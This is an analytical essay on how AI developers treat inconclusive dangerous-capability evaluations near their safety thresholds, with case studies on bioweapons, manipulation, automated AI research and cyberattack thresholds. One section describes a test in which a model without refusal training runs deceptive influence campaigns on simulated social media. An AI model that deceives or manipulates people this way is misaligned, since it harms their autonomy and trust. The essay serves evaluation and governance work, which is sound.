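When safeguards apply by default, a developer with a safe model gains from thorough testing, like a site owner under EPA's Scenario A, because only a clear "below" lifts the safeguards. This counters the objection that a developer might run a token evaluation to save money if it will have to apply the safeguards anyway. In the earlier example, going from 20 tasks to 40 raised the chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 30% from 42% to 81%. If unnecessary safeguards would cost $5 million, the extra 20 tasks are worth about $2 million to the developer.

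The objection is stronger when the safeguards are cheap or the developer expects to fail the test. Skipping the test may then be sensible for that threshold, but nobody learns how far above the threshold the model is. A policy with several levels can fix this by requiring a developer who accepts one level's safeguards without testing for that level to rule out that the model has reached the next level.

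The opposite worry is that an inconclusive result is never resolved. *Assessing the Cardiovascular Safety of Diabetes Therapies* (2008) warned that once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the safety trial, so patients can be exposed to an uncertain risk indefinitely. It suggested that FDA make continued approval depend on progress reports and milestones, and restrict or withdraw a drug if its maker missed them. Even a trial that goes well can take years. FDA approved liraglutide in 2010 on condition that its maker run one, and the results came in 2016, according to *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions*. Developers replace AI models much faster than that, so a model could be obsolete before anyone resolved its status.

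Deadlines should therefore bind whoever gains from leaving the question open. A developer that has released a model with reduced safeguards while it finishes a test gains from delay, so the permission should lapse on a fixed date unless the test has cleared the model. A developer that is provisionally applying full safeguards already wants an answer, but a reviewer might never look at its new evidence. The reviewer should then have a deadline, for example 60 days to accept the evidence or explain what is missing. A model in the gap needs no deadline for more data because its status is known. The rule for the gap should apply until the model, the tools or the policy changes.

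Clearances need expiry dates as well, because better prompts and tools raise what a model can do after release. A simple way to set the date is

months until expiry = (limit − upper confidence bound) ÷ expected gain per month

Suppose the limit is a 50% success rate and better tools raise a model's rate by one percentage point a month. A model that solved 35 of 100 tasks has an upper bound of about 44%, so its clearance lasts six months. If it solved 350 of 1,000, the bound is about 38% and the clearance lasts a year. A developer can therefore get a longer clearance by running a larger test. The monthly gain is uncertain and may come in jumps, so a policy should also end a clearance early if the developer trains the model further, or if someone publishes a technique that sharply improves similar models.

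If a model's test result is inconclusive, its provisional safeguards should also apply to any successor until that successor passes its own test. Otherwise a developer could avoid the safeguards by releasing a new version.

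## How developers have handled results near their thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was below its threshold for help with known biological weapons. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic could keep a model under ordinary safeguards only if it showed that the model was sufficiently far below each threshold. Otherwise it had to act as though the model had crossed. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" safeguards, though it did not say that the model was over the threshold. These safeguards include filters on dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

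Anthropic had also fixed limits for several tests beforehand, including the 2.8× limit in the planning trial, where Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×. But it had not fixed an error rate, so it had no rule for how far below 2.8× a result had to be. With nine people per group and the spread of scores in that trial (assuming the undefined ± is a standard deviation), a 5% error rate would have required an uplift of about 1.9× or less. Opus 4 would clearly have failed that test, and Anthropic would not have had to judge whether 2.53× was close to 2.8×.

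### Why Anthropic stopped relying on rule-out tests

By February 2026 Anthropic was also finding it hard to show that a model was below its threshold for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy's change log that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

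Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Earlier versions tied each capability threshold to a fixed set of safeguards. Version 3 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as nonbinding, and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

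Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that fixed capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high, either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. It called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

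Anthropic's other two reasons were unrelated to measurement. It thought the political climate had turned against regulation, and it expected the safeguards for levels above ASL-3 to be very hard for one company to provide, although it had managed those for ASL-3. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

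These reasons support different changes. If tests near a threshold are ambiguous, a developer can keep the old rule of treating unclear models as over the threshold and accept that this will happen often. The rule became hard to keep because the higher safeguards became more burdensome, which made the ambiguity matter much more.

In April 2026, Anthropic published the first system card (the safety report that comes with a model) under the new policy, for Claude Mythos Preview. In it, Anthropic said it would put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out". It still has to say whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it now presents that as one part of an overall judgement of risk. It also warned that this judgement was becoming harder to check, because Mythos Preview was at or near the maximum on many of the tests with objective scores. That left Anthropic with trends in performance,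 which it called very noisy, and reports from its own staff, which it called inherently subjective.

The new approach is better in one respect, because an overall assessment can count both safeguards and capabilities, which together affect the harm people care about. However, it also changes the burden of proof. In 2025 Anthropic had written down in advance what would follow from an unclear result, whereas under version 3 it decides case by case.

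### Rewording the novel-weapons threshold

At the time of the April card, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, because they made such teams more productive in general. It had meant much greater help, such as continuous access to a world-leading expert. On that reading, Mythos Preview was below the threshold, and Anthropic said it would probably revise the wording.

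Anthropic introduced the current "functionally substitute" test on 26 May, in version 3.3. It explained in one line that the change was meant to track the threat better.

Fourteen days later, Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos 5. It judged that the model had not crossed the reworded threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That is close to the old definition of crossing the threshold, which also specified the scale of the damage.

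Anthropic was right to change the wording of its threshold. Many existing models already exceeded the old one, so it couldn't identify which model needed new safeguards, and Anthropic announced this problem in April, before its verdict on Mythos 5. But the change raised the threshold just before a model came close to it, and readers have no measurement of how much higher it is now. Anthropic could have addressed this by giving its verdict on Mythos 5 under both wordings.

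The change in wording had less effect than it might appear to, because Anthropic restricted access to advanced dual-use biology (research that could serve either medicine or weapons) for Mythos 5 anyway. It kept the same restrictions for Mythos 5.1 in September.

### The evidence on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model had crossed the lower threshold, which covers known weapons, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having crossed it. Mythos 5.1 was generally more capable than those models, so Anthropic treated it the same way.

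Anthropic had benchmarks for each automated biology test, which it calls benchmarks of "notable capability":

| Test | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA-screening test | All 10 pathogens, by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
| Designing RNA and predicting its function | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Exceeded |
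| Predicting which virus shells assemble | A standard protein model | Exceeded |

In 2025 Anthropic drew stronger conclusions from high scores on the virology tasks and the DNA-screening test than it does now. It took a score above 80% on the virology tasks to mean that a model needed stronger safeguards, and it set the DNA-screening threshold at full success on one pathogen. Mythos 5.1 would have reached that DNA-screening threshold. Anthropic now doubts that the DNA test is a good measure of whether the designs would work in a laboratory, since the automatic grading can reject valid approaches and pass useless ones, and it plans to drop the test. The reason is sensible, but Anthropic could have given it before any model reached the original threshold.

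The last two tests concern novel weapons. Anthropic describes both as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient", so passing them could not alone put a model over the threshold. Anthropic based its verdict mainly on the judgments of people who had worked with Mythos 5.1. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of three chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the score for help like that of a world-leading expert. The reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak framings from users, sometimes misreported papers' findings, and made plans that ignored stated limits on staff or space.

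These observations are informative, but the panels were small. If the three chemistry experts were a random sample of such experts, the fact that none of them gave a 4 would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 63% of all such experts would give one.

An exercise with five teams came closer to testing the threshold itself. Each team paired biologists with experts in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant pathologists, and the other three had only general microbiologists. The teams with plant pathologists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the plant pathology teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario.

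A model that could substitute for scarce experts would produce this result. However, with only five teams, no ranking could have shown a difference at the 5% significance level, because the two specialist teams would take the top two places one time in ten even if expertise made no difference. The specialists also may not have been among the few world-leading experts the threshold is about. The exercise therefore leaves the question open, and Anthropic's confidence has to come from the weaknesses that reviewers described.

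Most of the experts used an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that those weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, and it acknowledged that this modestly reduced its confidence.

MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the verdict and criticised the verdict's dependence on exercises that take a lot of expert labour. By its count, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for the novel-weapons threshold since May. The news site gentic.news argues more generally that when a threshold is set at the final, catastrophic capability, crossing it is so hard to demonstrate that missing evidence tends to count as "not crossed". It proposes adding intermediate warning levels, which could be demonstrated earlier. The proposal is good if the warning levels are tied to actions. Anthropic's expanded safeguards for Mythos 5 already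 work like an intermediate level, but nobody outside the company knows what result triggers them.

### The newest Claude models

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity so that anyone can use it, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again judged the model to be below the novel-weapons threshold.

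The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but not with how Anthropic reached it. He described such assessments as a matter of "vibes", in which Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers go up a little, and then decides whether they are high enough. He thought this usually produced good decisions, but he wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

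In the system card figures he quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' 16 hours of work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. With eight-hour days, that is a speed-up of about 7.5 times, up from about 4. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers may therefore disagree about how close the model is to the threshold, depending on whether they look at the speed-up or at feasibility. If Anthropic had said beforehand that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 from most graders would count as crossing, these readers would have had to accept the same answer.

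Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden advance before it happened. Even a clearly stated limit would fail if the exercises didn't bring out the new ability.

### A manipulation score in the threshold range

Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be neither above nor below its threshold for manipulation. To reach Tier 2, the upper tier, a model must be able to run deceptive influence campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

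To test this, Anthropic had a version of the model without refusal training run campaigns lasting several simulated weeks on imitation social media, where platforms banned accounts and limited posting. The model attempted each of two scenarios eight times at the highest difficulty. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that these scores were within the range it associates with Tier 2 but classed the result as "inconclusive".

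One reason it gave was that the scores were so near the maximum that the test could no longer separate models close to the threshold. The other was that Claude simulated the campaigns' targets, and real people might not trust the model or keep the beliefs it gave them.

The second reason is persuasive, since the definition of Tier 2 requires effects on people. But it was true before the test began and would have applied to any score, so the test could never have put a model in Tier 2. It could only rule Tier 2 out, and with a score near the ceiling it can no longer do that either. It is accurate to call the result inconclusive, but that leaves open what should follow. Under a presumption of danger, the model would count as Tier 2 until a better test ruled that out. Anthropic said it would keep improving its safeguards while it built a more realistic evaluation. It also noted that the fully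 trained models refused to take part in these campaigns.

### Twice the normal pace of progress

Anthropic's verdicts on the threshold for automated AI research have also become less certain, even though that threshold is numerical (a doubling of the pace of progress). Mythos Preview improved faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research, but was less confident in its conclusion about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model. By September it was reporting early signs of a possible acceleration, but not a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. It based this assessment partly on internal measures, many of which it removed from the public version of its August risk report.

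Mowshowitz disputes the November verdict on this threshold. He cites a METR estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

An estimate of 1.9 with a plausible range that reaches 3 neither establishes nor rules out a factor of 2. Anthropic and Mowshowitz mostly disagree about what to presume. Anthropic is right if the model counts as below the threshold until someone shows a doubling, and Mowshowitz is right if it counts as above until someone rules one out. It is also unclear whether METR's figure measures the quantity that the threshold refers to. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the growth of AI capabilities, not in the productivity of researchers. If METR's figure is closer to a measure of researcher productivity, it could be above 2 without the threshold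 being met. To settle the dispute, the two sides would have to agree on the quantity and the presumption before anyone collected more data.

### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it outlined how it was strengthening safeguards. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

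In both cases OpenAI followed the rule that Anthropic had used for Opus 4. However, under OpenAI's framework an internal group makes the decision using holistic judgement, so an outsider could not have predicted either outcome from the scores.

Astra's unclear result was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The definition leaves open how many systems count as "many" and how often the model has to succeed.

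OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, calls GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level and describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Further testing had resolved the unclear result within weeks, but it has not resolved the unclear results for Anthropic's biology thresholds. One likely reason is that hacking is easier to test. Testers can check whether an exploit works on a real system, but they can't build a biological weapon to check the model's advice.

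### Margins at Google and in the EU code

Google tries to avoid the problem by placing an alert threshold below each critical level. When Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025, Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but that a later version might within months. It responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

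Suppose, for example, that the critical level is a success rate of 50%, and the alert goes off at 12 or more successes in 40 tasks, a rate of 30%. A model at the critical level would fail to set off the alert in only 0.3% of tests. A model with a success rate of 25%, far below the critical level, would set it off in 28% of tests. So many false alarms would be hard to accept if each one delayed a release, but they do little harm when the response is another round of testing. The alert only postpones the hard decision, because Google still has to judge whether a model that sets it off has reached the critical level.

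Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a different kind of margin, which it named a "scaling buffer". The tests were meant to ensure that a model that passed would not cross the threshold before training had been scaled up sixfold. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

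The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk and apply them with a safety margin that suits the risk. In setting the margin, they have to consider whether capabilities may improve after the assessment, whether the tests brought out everything the model can do, how accurate similar assessments have been, and whether users could get round the safeguards. Running more trials would not reduce most of these sources of error. The code does not set an error rate or the size of the margin, so a company could comply with a small margin if it justified the choice.

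Even a small margin might matter for the manipulation result. Anthropic wrote its manipulation tiers into the framework it uses to comply with the EU code and California law. A model that scores in the Tier 2 range can hardly be a safe distance below Tier 2 on that test. To claim that it is, Anthropic would have to argue that the test overstates the danger by a large enough amount, which it can't do until it has a test with real people.

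### What the developers had fixed beforehand

None of these thresholds came with a published error rate. The developers differed more in whether they had set a limit and a rule for unclear results:

| Case | Limit set beforehand | Rule for an unclear result | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, known weapons | Scores on several tests | Act as though the model had crossed | Applied stronger safeguards |
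| Mythos 5.1, novel weapons | Benchmarks for single tests, none for the verdict | Left to judgement | Judged it below, kept expanded safeguards |
| Mythos 5.1, manipulation | A score range | Left to judgement | Called it inconclusive, planned a new test |
| Mythos 5.2, AI research | Twice the normal pace | Left to judgement | Judged it below |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | Indicative scores | Left to judgement | Treated it as High |
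| GPT-6 Astra, hacking | A description without numbers | Left to judgement | Tested further, then classed it as Critical |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hacking | An alert threshold | Test more often, hasten safeguards | Followed the rule |

Developers seem to have been most cautious where safeguards already existed. Anthropic and OpenAI had biological filters in place, and extending them to an uncertain case was a relatively small burden. No similar set of filters was ready for AI research or manipulation, and unclear results in those areas did not lead to a new classification. Seven cases are too few to prove a pattern, but this is what one would expect when the developer that decides the classification also bears the burden of the safeguards.

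### Expert judgement or fixed rules

The best argument for judgement is that the fixed rules available so far would have given wrong answers. Many ordinary models had crossed the old novel-weapons threshold if it was read literally. A rule based on the quick biology tests would put nearly every new model over the threshold, including those that still make order-of-magnitude errors in planning. Experts can also notice things that a score leaves out. In the crop-disease exercise, for example, specialists saw that using several resistance genes that act on connected pathways would involve a tradeoff the model had not mentioned. A developer that commits to a number also has to choose that number before understanding the threat, and the number may be obsolete within a few months.

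The record partly supports this argument. Mowshowitz, one of the sharper critics of the process, thinks most of the decisions were good. In biology, judgement led to more safeguards than the formal verdicts required.

But most of these failures came from badly chosen limits, and expert judgement needs a limit too. An expert who says that a model is "not yet" a substitute for a world-leading scientist is comparing it with some standard. If that standard isn't stated, the expert can raise it a little with each new model without noticing. The DNA test and the virology tasks show that this can happen even with numerical limits, because people tend to find good reasons to discount a high score after a model has achieved it.

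Expert judgement can also have an error rate. Suppose a developer announces that it will clear a model only if no expert on a panel gives it the top rating, and that it wants to catch any model that 30% of such experts would rate that highly. A panel of three would miss such a model 34% of the time (0.7³), and a panel of nine would miss it 4% of the time. The developer commits only to how it will use the ratings, so the experts can still draw on everything they know.

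The 30% would itself be a guess, because nobody has a model known to be over the novel-weapons threshold to test the panel on. If the experts shared a blind spot, the real error rate would also be higher than the calculated one. A developer could reasonably revise such a rule every few months, but it would need to publish the revision before testing the next model and say how the previous model would have done under it.
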